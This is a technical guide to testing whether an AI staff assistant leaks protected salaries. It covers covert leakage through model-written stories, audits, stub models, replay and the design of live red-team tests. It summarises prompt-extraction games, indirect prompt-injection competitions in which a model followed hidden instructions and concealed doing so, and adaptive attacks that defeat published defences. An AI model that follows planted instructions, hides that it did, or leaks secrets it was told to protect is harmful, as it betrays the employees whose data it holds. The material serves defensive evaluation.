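The stronger instruction lowered the guesser's accuracy to well below 50% for every model except DeepSeek V3.2. The other models steered their stories away from the secret, so the guesser tended to pick the other story. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to hide "patience", it wrote about a furious man smashing a plate and speeding down a highway.

An attacker who knows about this tendency can reverse every answer. GPT-5.4's copy was right 8.8% of the time, so the opposite choice would have been right 91.2% of the time. If a guesser has the same accuracy a on every pair, the information in its answer, in bits, is

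1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

This measure is 0 bits when a is 50% and 1 bit when a is 0% or 100%. It is 0.57 bits for GPT-5.4 under the stronger instruction and 0.26 bits for Llama 4 under the ordinary one. The GPT-5.4 stories, which fooled the guesser most often, therefore carried about twice as much information as the Llama 4 stories.

Answers can contain a signal even when average accuracy is near 50%. Under the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.4's copy always chose correctly for "entropy" and never for "bracket". Someone who knew which words produced reversed answers could use both results, even though they cancel out in the average.

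Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also give a clue to a secret by leaving it out of a story. Under the stronger instruction, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even when the secret was an unrelated word such as "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. One such story reveals little on its own, but a reader who knew that the model usually wrote about lighthouses could notice that this one didn't.

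#### Two candidates or thousands

The stronger instruction made the word much harder to name. Across the seven models, correct answers fell from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210. Choosing between two known words is easier than naming the secret one, because the evidence only has to favour one word over the other.

Suppose a story is four times as likely if the secret is "violin" as if it is any other candidate, and all the candidates started out equally likely. With two candidates, the probability of "violin" is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. With 41 candidates, it is 4 / (4 + 40), or 9%, and with 10,000 it is 0.04%. Five independent stories, each four times as likely if the secret is "violin", would raise the probability among 41 candidates to 4⁵ / (4⁵ + 40), or 96%.

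#### Tasks with little room to vary

Short jokes carried no detectable signal, with accuracy between 46% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke for 11 of its 15 secrets. Llama 4's five-paragraph essays gave away the word through their choice of topic, but accuracy on the other four models' essays stayed near chance. Essays were almost as long as stories, so length alone does not explain the difference between them. A task with a fixed form leaves fewer choices for the secret to influence.

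Larger models leaked more in the two families that Holtzman and West compared by size. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave no detectable signal, while the 70-billion-parameter model's stories were matched correctly 84% of the time. A company therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will leak less through its writing, even if it is better at refusing direct requests.

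### What this means for 40 salaries

The staff assistant meets some conditions of the digit attack. An employee may know which model it uses and knows the format of a salary. The earlier example also has only 41 possible salaries, fewer than the 100 possible two-digit codes.

The salary rule differs mainly in that it covers a whole column of numbers rather than one value. Fairoze and colleagues placed several other numbers in the context beside the protected one. Their decoders recovered the protected number from four of the six models and did no better than chance on the other two. These contexts were often harder to attack. When the protected number was one line in a memory file full of other figures, the decoders recovered 60% of two-digit codes exactly from Gemini 3.1 Pro but 3% from Claude Opus 4.6. For four-digit codes, recovery from Claude Opus 4.6 across all the contexts with extra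 numbers was between 0.3% and 2.2%, far above chance but far below the best-case 82%.

Neither study tested a context with 40 protected numbers. The model might avoid all of them or none of them. Even if it avoided them all, a list of missing figures would tell the engineer what people in the company earn, but not which figure is Ana's. To link a figure to her, he would need replies that depend on her record in particular.

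Some requests are therefore more likely to carry a useful signal than others:

| Kind of request | Possible signal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented pay figures | Real salaries appear too rarely | Strong for one designated code, untested for 40 salaries |
| A suggested salary for a job like Ana's | The estimate moves towards her pay | Research on anchoring |
| Free text about Ana | Tone, length or choice of detail | Stories and user memories |
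| A short answer with a fixed form | Probably very little | Short jokes |

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar effects in language models. A salary suggestion could therefore reveal roughly what Ana earns even if the model never mentions her. The other 39 records might make it harder to attribute a clue to her. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), details in a prompt influenced what models wrote almost as much when the details belonged to a different person, so text about Ana could reflect a colleague's record.

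An attacker has time to collect many replies, because salaries may stay the same for a year. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which small firms disguise their prices and costs before sending them to a model provider. With one disguise method, a simulated provider recovered 25% of profit margins from a single prompt and 59% from 16 linked prompts, each with a new disguise. The experiment concerned numbers in prompts, not in replies, but it shows why one safe reply is poor evidence that a long series will be safe.

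Secrets in free text are harder to assess. The digit method needs a fixed list of possible values, and a personnel note about why Ana received a warning has no such list. Holtzman and West used single words, and the user-memory test covered whole statements but checked only whether they were present. An attacker who already suspects something can turn a free-text secret into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ana received a warning at all. Fairoze and colleagues leave free-text secrets to future work and point out that nobody knows how to train a model to write neutrally about every possible secret.

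## What can be measured without a live model

Estimating how often a model breaks the salary rule requires responses from that model. In Uppala's experiment, three models received the same tasks and the same kind of restriction, yet chose forbidden tools at rates from 4% to 37%. Someone who had seen only the tasks and the restriction would have had to predict the same rate for all three, and would have been wrong about at least two.

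A company can test much of the staff assistant before it runs the model, because most of the assistant is ordinary software that looks up roles, finds records and assembles text. Testers can also check their own test equipment at this stage.

### Counting exposures

A model can't copy a colleague's salary from a context that doesn't contain it, so an exposure audit can set an upper limit on disclosure.

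Suppose the company has changed the staff assistant so that it searches the salary file and adds only the records that seem to match the question. An auditor takes a log of 10,000 requests and, for each one:

1. identifies the requester from the sign-in system, not from the message;
2. lists every salary record in the context, including any in earlier messages, tool results and saved memories;
3. checks each record against the policy table;
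4. counts the request as an exposure if the context held at least one record that the requester may not see.

If 1,200 of the requests are exposures, the share that disclosed a salary from the context is

share with an exposure × share of exposures that led to a disclosure

The first factor is 12%. The second could be anything from 0 to 100%, so their product is between 0 and 12% whatever the model does. The developer then adds a permission filter to the search and runs the same 10,000 searches again. If only 30 exposures remain, the maximum falls to 0.3%.

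The second run needs no language model if ordinary code chooses the search terms. In applications where the model chooses them, the auditor has to reuse the recorded terms and assume the model would choose the same ones again.

The filter makes the ceiling 40 times lower but doesn't make the model more reliable. The model might still disclose a salary in all 30 of the remaining exposures. The original assistant puts all 40 records in every context, so every request from outside HR is an exposure. Even without a log, we can calculate that the ceiling for those employees is 100%.

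#### What the ceiling assumes

The log must contain everything the application sent to the model. If it holds only the user's message and the search results, the auditor will miss a salary column that arrived through a database query.

The list of entitlements must also be correct. A manager who left HR in March but kept the HR role in the company directory will still appear entitled to all 40 records. Uppala's system removed forbidden tools before the model saw them, but its rate of zero also depends on a trustworthy source of identities and on nobody having tampered with the register of tools.

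The ceiling also assumes that nothing passes between sessions outside the log. An application might store a reply that gives an HR manager a salary, then serve it when an engineer asks the same question. The engineer's own context would contain no salary, so the audit would record no exposure.

An audit that checks only what requesters may see also misses disclosures to other people. Dong and colleagues distinguish between permission to see data and permission to pass it on for a particular purpose. An HR manager may see every salary, so the audit does not count her request for a letter to a job applicant as an exposure, even if instructions hidden in the applicant's CV could make the model put salaries in the letter. The auditor also has to check what each recipient of the output may see.

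Finally, the ceiling describes only past requests. If all 30 remaining exposures came from questions about the sales team's organisation chart, an employee who discovers this can ask about the chart every day. The auditor should find out what the remaining exposures have in common, since the developer may be able to remove them all with one correction to the search.

### Reviewing the policy

A policy review needs only the disclosure rule, the rest of the system prompt and a description of how users sign in. Reviewers look for requests to which the text gives no answer, or gives two. In the staff assistant they might find these defects:

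| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Another instruction tells the model to answer every budget question in full |
| Undefined requester | The rule does not mention contractors or former employees |
| Unverifiable identity | The rule refers to HR managers, but the application does not send the user's role |
| Undefined data | The rule does not say whether a bonus counts as salary |
| Missing recipient | The rule does not cover text that an HR manager will send to someone else |

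Two people can find such defects by filling in the policy table separately and comparing their answers. Where they disagree, the rule is probably unclear or the company has not decided what it wants.

The number of defects doesn't determine the failure rate, because a contradiction might affect half of all requests or none, and a model can break a clear rule. Careful preparation also guarantees little. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams wrote system prompts to protect a secret string and could add filters to the model's output. The defences that the fewest attackers broke won cash prizes. The organisers accepted 44 defences, and attackers broke every one at least once.

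Reviewers can't reliably judge which wording a model will follow, since the strictest rule Dong and colleagues tested worked on the DeepSeek models but not on the Claude models.

### Testing the equipment with a stub model

A stub model is a program that returns scripted responses in place of a language model. Testers use it to check the test harness, which is the software that sends requests, stores responses, passes them to the leak detector and counts the results. The testers wrote the responses, so they know what the count should be.

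Testers who script a few responses for a stub will find out how their harness handles them before this affects a real result. For example, the harness might cut off long replies before the sentence that contains the salary, or count a lost connection as a refusal. It might also count a badly formed tool call as free of disclosure, as Dong and colleagues did.

#### How good is the leak detector?

Suppose testers plant 200 leaks and the detector catches 170. Its sensitivity, the share of leaks it catches, is 85%. They also script 500 clean responses, and the detector wrongly flags 10. Its specificity, the share of clean responses it passes, is 98%.

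The sensitivity depends on which leaks the testers planted, as this invented breakdown shows:

| Form of the leak | Planted | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Reformatted, such as "61k" | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Written in words or translated | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Paraphrased or approximate | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |

If only 5% of leaks are exact and the rest are paraphrases or approximations, as in the medical test by Srivastav and colleagues, this detector would catch about 53% of them (0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 50%). Testers should therefore report sensitivity separately for each form of leak, though the figures will cover only the forms they thought to plant.

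The clean responses need as much care. A reply about holiday dates is a weak test because a detector that looks for salaries will easily pass it. Better examples are a refusal that mentions the public pay scale, a budget total that happens to equal someone's salary, and a correct reply to an HR manager.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for a real detector. The paper draws on an online game in which players wrote prompts to guard an access code and attacked one another's prompts. It notes that searching for the exact code misses hints that let an attacker work it out. The researchers asked GPT-4 to judge whether each of a small set of responses leaked the code, and half of them did. GPT-4 caught 84% of the leaks, and 97% of the responses it flagged were real leaks.

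The 97% would be much lower in a test where leaks are rare. With equal numbers of leaks and clean responses, these figures imply that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the clean ones. If only 10 responses in 1,000 leak, a detector with the same error rates flags about 8 real leaks and 26 clean responses, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. Testers who know the detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct a measured leak rate for these errors.

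Scripts can also test whether a detector catches a leak spread across several responses. In the SaTML contest, some attackers extracted a secret one character per conversation, and the organisers' data mark only the last conversation as a success. Testers can script a stub to reveal one digit of a salary in each of five sessions and check whether their detector flags the leak.

### Replaying a recorded run

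Developers can also take the scripted responses from a real incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records each step in which an AI agent calls the model, calls another program or chooses what to do next. A full replay returns the recorded output for every step without calling the model, so it tests only the code between the steps. In a "cut-point replay", the developer chooses some steps to run again with new code, while the others return their recorded output.

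Suppose an engineer obtained Ana's salary because the model requested a payroll search and the search program returned every row. The developer then adds a permission check to that program. A cut-point replay can run the new program on the model's recorded request, which shows whether the check blocks that request. It can't show whether the model would try another route to the same data after receiving an error.

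Chawla and Koul tested cut-point replay on six incidents, such as an oversized refund and an email to too many people. They made 192 small changes to the corrected programs, and cut-point replay detected 51 of them. A comparison method that returned recorded outputs at every step detected none, because the changed code never ran. For the same reason, it gave the corrected programs the same failing result as the faulty ones.

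Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 had no effect on the one input in the recording. The other 31 altered details that the tests deliberately ignored, and none allowed the recorded unsafe action. A test based on one incident is therefore useful but narrow. The researchers wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together and used a simulated model, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would find in a real application.

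Tests of disclosure rules can fail in much the same way as the comparison method. If a developer rewrites the salary rule and then replays the model's recorded responses, the test returns the same refusals whether the new rule is better, worse or missing. Passing 500 regression tests that use recorded responses would therefore not show that the new rule works.

Sending the old requests to the model again avoids this problem, but it is a live test. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recording tool, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment, because the models that companies offer online change over time.

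Recordings also create a privacy problem, since a full record of the staff assistant's contexts is another copy of the payroll. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before it stores a record, but if it deletes the salaries, a leak detector has no values to search for. Giving each salary its own invented replacement, used everywhere that salary appears in the record, would protect the data and keep the record usable for detecting leaks.

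### Rescoring recorded responses

A company can measure a real failure rate from its logs, because they contain the model's responses. Suppose reviewers read the replies to the 1,200 exposures in the log and find 18 disclosures. The assistant then disclosed a salary in 1.5% of exposures, or 0.18% of all requests. These rates apply to one version of the model, one prompt, and the people who happened to use the assistant, most of whom were probably not trying to break the rule.

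The same log cannot provide a failure rate for a new prompt. Any change to the context can change the probability of every reply, as the toy case showed. Conversations would also go differently, since an employee who receives a refusal writes a different next message from one who receives an answer. The permission filter causes the same problem. According to the log, 30 exposures would remain, but the filter may have removed other records from those contexts, so the old replies are not reliable evidence even for those 30.

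Pfister and colleagues ran into this problem with data from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password. They wanted to compare a strong system prompt with two defences that combined a weaker prompt with a filter, but each player had sent each attack only once, against a single defence. They had to resend the last message of every session to the models under all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three, so knowing that an attack failed against one defence is weak evidence that it will fail against another.

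Logs are more useful for testing changes applied after the model replies. The SaTML data include the model's output before and after each filter, so a developer can run a new filter on the original output and count how many recorded leaks it would have stopped. That count is valid for those replies, but it may overstate how well the filter would stop future attackers, who can see what it blocks and ask for the secret in another form.

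#### What the old attack datasets contain

Researchers have released several large collections of attacks on secrets in prompts. All the recorded responses in these three come from models that are now of historical interest:

| Dataset | Year | Recorded attacks | Models that players attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | 2023 | 126,808 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| SaTML contest | 2024 | 137,063 conversations | GPT-3.5, Llama-2 70B |
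| Gandalf | 2024 | 279,675 messages | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini |

Successful attacks are easier to identify in game logs than in company logs, because a player who learns the secret uses it, while an engineer who learns Ana's salary leaves no such record. Toyer and colleagues could therefore count an attack as successful when the player entered the right code immediately afterwards, even if the code never appeared in the reply.

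Large numbers of attacks do not make the rates precise, because many of the attacks are near copies. The 137,063 SaTML conversations begin with only 40,878 different messages, and the choice of unit changes the result enormously:

| Unit | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,461 of 137,063 | 4% |
| Pairs of an attacking team and a defence | 610 of 1,186 | 51% |
| Defences | 44 of 44 | 100% |

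The data also reflect who kept playing. In Gandalf, players reached the three compared defences only after beating an easier level, and the difficulty of that level depended on the model. The people who attacked GPT-4o mini at the later levels may therefore have been more skilled than those who attacked GPT-3.5.

Selection is even stronger when researchers turn a collection into a benchmark. For their test of code extraction, Toyer and colleagues kept only pairs of attack and defence in which the attack had defeated at least two of three older models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such selection can raise a success rate. In a public competition, people hid instructions in material that AI agents had to process. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the hidden instructions and concealed that it had done so in 8.5% of attempts.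 When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, its rate was 45%.

An attack that succeeded once does not always succeed again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A company can still use old attacks in a live test, but it can't learn anything about its own model from the recorded answers. A good score against well-known attacks may also only mean that the developer trained the model on them.

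### Published rates as a starting estimate

A prior is an estimate made before seeing any results from the system in question. Published failure rates can serve as a prior, as long as the estimate reflects how much those rates vary.

Uppala's three rates with a written restriction were 4%, 11.5% and 37%. Suppose a company plans to use a fourth model and has no reason to expect it to be better or worse than those three. The new model then has a 1 in 4 chance of having the lowest rate of the four and a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest, so there is an even chance that its rate falls outside the published range.

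A standard statistical method gives wider ranges for greater confidence. It converts each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that no prediction can fall below 0 or above 100%. The prediction for one more model is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here m is the average of the three log-odds (−1.92) and s is their standard deviation (1.33). The multiplier t comes from a table for samples of this size, and is 0.82, 1.89 or 4.30 for the three levels of confidence below. Converting the results back to rates gives:

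| Chance that the range contains the new model's rate | Predicted range |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% to 34% |
| 80% | 0.8% to 73% |
| 95% | 0.02% to 99% |

The 95% range excludes almost nothing. These figures also assume that log-odds follow a bell-shaped curve across models, and three observations are too few to check that. A company choosing a current flagship model might reasonably expect a rate near the lower end, but it would be relying on evidence other than these figures.

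Adding studies does not necessarily narrow the prediction. Across the five models that Dong and colleagues tested, the share of sessions with a disclosure ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%. Those sessions involved copying personal details into a form, while Uppala measured the choice of a forbidden tool. The company would have to decide which task is closer to a question about Ana's salary. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 configurations, so another comparable one has only a 2 in 33 chance of falling outside their range. But across just six of those configurations, failure rates ranged from 0.7% to 44% when users challenged a disclosure rule.

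Serpa and colleagues, who tested far more models than anyone else, explicitly do not claim that one model's behaviour predicts another's. Published rates can still help a company choose which models to test first, and they give good reason to doubt a claim that failures are impossible.

### Simulating a test before running it

In a simulation, the tester assumes a failure rate and has a computer generate imaginary results. This can show whether a planned test is large enough to detect failures at that rate.

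Suppose a team can afford 1,000 responses and wants to know whether to use 50 questions 20 times each or 1,000 questions once each. It assumes an average failure rate of 1% and considers two ways in which the failures could occur:

| Assumed pattern of failures | Chance of seeing none with 50 questions, 20 times each | Chance of seeing none with 1,000 questions, once each |
|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% |
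| 1% of questions always fail and the rest never do | 61% | 0.004% |

If failures depend on the wording, the first plan will probably miss them all (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%), because repeating a safe question 20 times reveals nothing new. A short calculation is enough here, but simulation can handle more complicated plans, such as sessions of different lengths with an imperfect detector.

The simulation assumes a 1% failure rate, so an average of 1.00% across a million simulated responses is not evidence that the staff assistant fails 1% of the time.

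#### Invented responses

The same circularity is harder to notice when the imaginary results look like real conversations. An analyst might write 100 plausible replies from the staff assistant, or ask a language model to write them. If 12 of the replies reveal a salary, the resulting "leak rate" of 12% only measures how often the writer included a leak.

A language model is no better than a person at writing the example replies. Asking it what the assistant might say is a different task from having it answer the engineer's question, given the salary rule and the records. Models are also poor at producing examples in realistic proportions, as Jang and colleagues found with random numbers. A model could even describe its own behaviour wrongly, since Kariyappa and Suh found that a model can recognise violations of a rule and still commit them.

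Invented replies are useful as scripts for a stub model, because testers need to know in advance which replies leak. Any report that uses them should say who or what wrote them, so that readers do not mistake them for observations.

### Testing a substitute model

Some companies can't send test data to the commercial model they plan to use, so they test an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) on their own computers instead. If that model receives the full context and answers the requests, this is a live test that measures a real failure rate, but for a different system from the one the company plans to use.

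Testing one model in place of another can be misleading. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same 630 combinations of a web task and a planted message, and recorded whether each model clicked the attacker's button or link. GPT-5 did so in 80 cases (13%) and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in 273 (43%). A company that planned to use GPT-5 but tested DeepSeek-R1 would have overestimated the rate more than threefold. Testing GPT-5 in place of DeepSeek-R1 would have made the planned system look far safer than it was.

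The two models' failures were related, though. About 71 attacks worked on both models, which is 89% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 and 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. If the failures had been unrelated, about 35 attacks would have worked on both. A substitute model can therefore help testers find promising attacks, even though it gives the wrong success rate.

Testing on a substitute model can also lead developers to the wrong attacks. In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that developed its attacks on Qwen and then ran them on Claude would have reported a failure rate of zero. But direct attacks on Claude succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and those successful attacks then worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

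Choosing a related model may help, because *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same company tend to have similar weaknesses. But when Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two Google models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

A more direct way to judge whether two models are similar enough is to compare how they represent text internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open-weight models using jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. It finds that when two models have very similar internal representations, attacks that are strong against one tend to be strong against the other. Results varied among less similar models. But measuring this similarity requires access to the internals of both models, which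 a company doesn't have when it buys a commercial service.

### Which claims each procedure supports

The examples below use the figures for the staff assistant where there are any.

| Procedure | Valid claim | Invalid claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure audit | After filtering, at most 0.3% of the logged requests could disclose a salary from the context | The model discloses a salary in at most 0.3% of exposures |
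| Policy review | The rule does not say what contractors may see | The rule is clear, so the model will follow it |
| Stub model | The detector caught 85% of the planted leaks | The assistant passed a leak test |
| Replay with recorded responses | The new permission check blocks the recorded search | The new wording of the rule prevents the disclosure |
| Rescoring the company's own log | The logged version disclosed a salary in 1.5% of exposures | The next version will disclose a salary in 1.5% of exposures |
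| Rescoring released attack data | These attacks worked on models from 2023 and 2024 | Current models fail at the same rate |
| Published rates | Rates differ so much between models that ours needs its own test | Our model's rate will be between 4% and 37% |
| Simulation | If 1% of questions always fail, a test with 50 questions has a 61% chance of missing them all | The assistant failed in 1% of simulated requests, so its failure rate is 1% |
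| Substitute model | The substitute failed at the measured rate | The planned model will fail at that rate |

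## Designing a test on the live model

In a live test, a team sends requests to the model the company plans to use, running inside the planned application, and records how often the responses reveal a forbidden salary. The steps below test the staff assistant and are listed in order.

### Permission and a test copy

Testers need permission from the application's owner, and they should check that the model provider's terms allow attack tests. They should attack only a copy of the staff assistant that contains only made-up employee records, because a successful attack on the real one would disclose a real person's salary. The copy needs the same prompts, search and tools as the original, except that any tool that sends messages outside the company should only record them.

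*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that browse the web reveal private facts through the options they click. All 9,760 sessions used fictional users and websites that ran on the researchers' own computers.

### Four conditions

The team runs the same forbidden requests under four conditions. The last column shows invented results, as the share of requests for which the leak detector finds the colleague's real figure in the reply:

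| Condition | Requested salary in the context | Rule | Output filter | Salary detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Yes | No | No | 60% |
| Rule | Yes | Yes | No | 4% |
| Salary withheld | No | Yes | No | 1% |
| Rule and filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5% |

The first two rows show that the rule lowered the rate from 60% to 4%. Without the "no rule" condition, the company could not tell whether the rule or the model's own caution kept the rate low. In the tool-call experiment by Dong and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing in six sessions without a rule and disclosed data in 5 of 18 sessions with one. Its fairly low rate with a rule therefore does not show that the rule helped.

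In the withheld condition, the testers remove Ana's salary and change nothing else. If the detector still reports her figure, the model guessed it or the detector made a mistake. If such guesses and mistakes are equally common when her salary is present, about 3 of the 4 percentage points in the second row are real disclosures from the context.

Shahriar and colleagues also compared their results with a baseline. Their agents learned a private fact on one website and then, despite an instruction to keep it private, picked the matching option on another site in 61.1% of sessions. Some agents might have picked that option anyway, so the researchers ran other sessions that skipped the first website. Agents in those sessions chose the neutral option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had learned the fact.

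Removing Ana's salary from her record may also make the model reply that it has no record of her pay. The testers can avoid this by replacing her salary with a different random one and checking the replies for the original. Shahriar and colleagues did something similar by changing which fact the agent had learned. Agents chose a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched the fact they had learned and in 1.2% when it did not.

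The last condition shows what the filter adds. For single requests, the testers can run the filter on the saved replies from the "rule" condition. This requires no extra calls, and random variation between replies cannot affect the comparison. Conversations need separate runs, because a blocked reply would change what follows.

The test also needs requests that should succeed. If an HR manager asks for Ana's salary and the assistant can't produce it, a disclosure rate of zero for engineers may only mean that the search is broken. Dong and colleagues included such a check when they tested whether a customer's income influenced the product tier an agent offered. They found no influence when the policy prohibited it, but both models matched the tier to the income in all 30 calls when the policy allowed it, so the experiment could have detected an effect.

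That experiment also showed why a test needs to measure the ordinary variation between replies. All 120 pairs of replies for the same income differed, so the differences in 58 of the 60 pairs for different incomes do not show that income influenced the replies.

The testers should run the trials for all conditions in a single random order. If they ran "no rule" on Monday and "rule" on Tuesday, an overnight change to the provider's service would look like an effect of the rule.

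### Canaries and invented salaries

Each record in the test copy should hold a realistic invented salary and a canary, such as a random 16-character payroll code. The code is practically impossible to guess, while the salary shows how the model handles the kind of data the company wants to protect.

The original rule does not mention payroll codes, so the test version has to cover them. Because this changes the wording being tested, the team should also run some trials with the original rule and no codes.

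Fazlija and colleagues generated salaries from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of $80,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000, leaving out extreme values. They assigned names at random, so names were unrelated to pay. For the staff assistant, the testers could draw each salary from a plausible range for the job. They should avoid round numbers, because a random guess is right 2.4% of the time among 41 whole thousands, but 0.0025% of the time among the 40,000 whole numbers from 40,000 to 79,999.

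The testers should draw new values for every trial, because a model's stock answer can match a fixed value by chance and look like a leak. Suppose the assistant says "around 60,000" whenever someone asks about pay in sales. If Ana's invented salary is always 60,000, the detector reports a disclosure every time. If her salary varies randomly over the 41 values, the same answer matches in only 2.4% of trials.

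A fixed value can also contaminate later trials. If an attacking program receives the value in one trial, it may include the value in a later message, and a reply that repeats that message then looks like a disclosure. Serpa and colleagues used a single code for every model in NEVAN and prevented this problem by removing the code from each reply before it reached their attacking agent. Their design still cannot show whether another code would have produced the same results.

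When they tested models without tools, Evertz and colleagues drew a new four-digit secret for each trial. They also drew the system prompt at random from 2,000 versions, which a language model had written from 20 handwritten ones, so their results depend less on any one secret or wording. Four digits are rather few for a canary, though, because a year or a room number can match by chance.

### The fixed requests

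A fixed set of requests lets the team compare conditions and, later, versions of the assistant. It should cover the ways in which forbidden requests arrive:

- direct questions about a colleague's salary;
- ordinary tasks that tempt the model to use one, such as filling in a budget form;
- false claims about the requester's identity;
- requests in other languages or for unusual output formats;
- conversations that approach the salary over several turns;
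- documents with planted instructions, such as a CV that an HR manager asks the assistant to process.

A test should include attacks in languages other than English. In NEVAN, 170 of the 300 models that revealed the code, including four released after the catalogue was fixed, first did so in response to an attack that involved another language. An English-only test could therefore miss a common way of extracting the code. The campaign opened with a translation request, so this count does not show that translation is the most effective attack.

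Each forbidden request should have a permitted counterpart. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes "safe twins", tasks in which the requested action is proper, and counts refusing them as a violation. For the staff assistant, an engineer and an HR manager can ask for Ana's salary in identical words, so that only the sign-in information differs. Comparing the two responses shows whether the assistant uses that information. Other permitted requests should come from employees asking for their own salaries.

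The test needs several wordings of each request because small changes can have large effects. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) asked seven models to print their confidential instructions in various formats. Adding one word to a format's name could substantially change how often the models complied.

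The testers should also check that the model can produce each format or language they use in the test. Otherwise, a model that writes poor Finnish might appear to protect salaries especially well in Finnish. Sahu and colleagues first tried each format on harmless text and kept only those the model could handle.

They wrote 80 system prompts and kept only the 46 whose secrets no model revealed when asked directly. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the format, and requests for structured formats often extracted the secret more than 90% of the time. But the selection removed the prompts that were easiest to break, so the results do not give an overall failure rate. Similarly, a team that drops the requests its assistant fails most easily would make the rule look better than it is.

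### The adaptive attacker

People usually write fixed attacks before they see the rule under test, and a developer can adjust the rule until those attacks stop working. But a determined employee reads each refusal and tries something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against planted instructions and harmful requests. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods that proposed many messages, scored the results and built on the most promising messages. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

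Like a disclosure rule, two of the defences relied on the text of the prompt. One marked off trusted text and told the model to pay attention to it, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Filters did only somewhat better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against a fourth.

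These percentages do not predict how the staff assistant will perform, because none of the tests measured whether a model protected salary records and the attackers had a great deal of computing power. But the rates rose sharply when only the attacks changed, which is strong evidence that a low failure rate against a fixed list of attacks does little to predict the failure rate against a persistent attacker.

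Adaptive attacks can fail. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), attackers could revise their approach over several turns. Across four scenarios involving session data, vendor assessments, employees' email addresses and card numbers, they succeeded in 1 of 60 runs against a Claude Opus model, 3 against a Gemini model and none against GPT-5.4. However, each scenario had only 15 runs per model, and an attack that works 10% of the time has a 21% chance of failing in all 15.

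The result of an adaptive test depends on how much effort goes into the attack, so the team has to set a limit on that effort and report it. For example, the team could run a named attacking model 30 times, with up to 50 messages per run, and give it the text of the rule but none of the salaries. Each run should start without any memory of the others. The team can then report the share of runs that succeed within 50 messages.

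The attacking program should not receive more help than an employee would. An engineer who gets a plausible figure from the assistant may not know whether it is right, so a program that receives the detector's verdict after each message has an advantage. Allowing this advantage may be reasonable in a cautious test, but the testers should report it. The program may also learn to fool the detector instead of obtaining salaries, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

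Human testers are worth adding if the company can afford them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so the 100% doesn't measure how often a typical employee would succeed.

### Choosing what to vary

The fixed requests can also show which features of the application affect the failure rate. The main candidates are the rule's wording and position, the length of the context, the model version, the reasoning setting, the available tools and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

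Changing two test conditions at once makes a result hard to interpret. Evertz and colleagues found that attacks extracted a secret from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, in 22.4% of trials when it had no tools and 63.0% when it had one. But the secret was in the system prompt when the model had no tools and in the tool's data when it had one. The tool may have caused the increase, or the model may have protected the system prompt better than retrieved data.

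The secret's position in the prompt can matter on its own. When Holtzman and West moved the secret word from the system prompt to the user's message, every model's stories became easier to match to the right word. For GPT-5.4, matching accuracy rose from 42% to 56%, although the first figure is about as far below chance as the second is above it.

A factorial plan tests every combination of the chosen settings. Suppose the team chooses four factors with two settings each:

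- a plain or a detailed rule;
- the rule before or after the records;
- reasoning off or on;
- no tools, or email and file storage.

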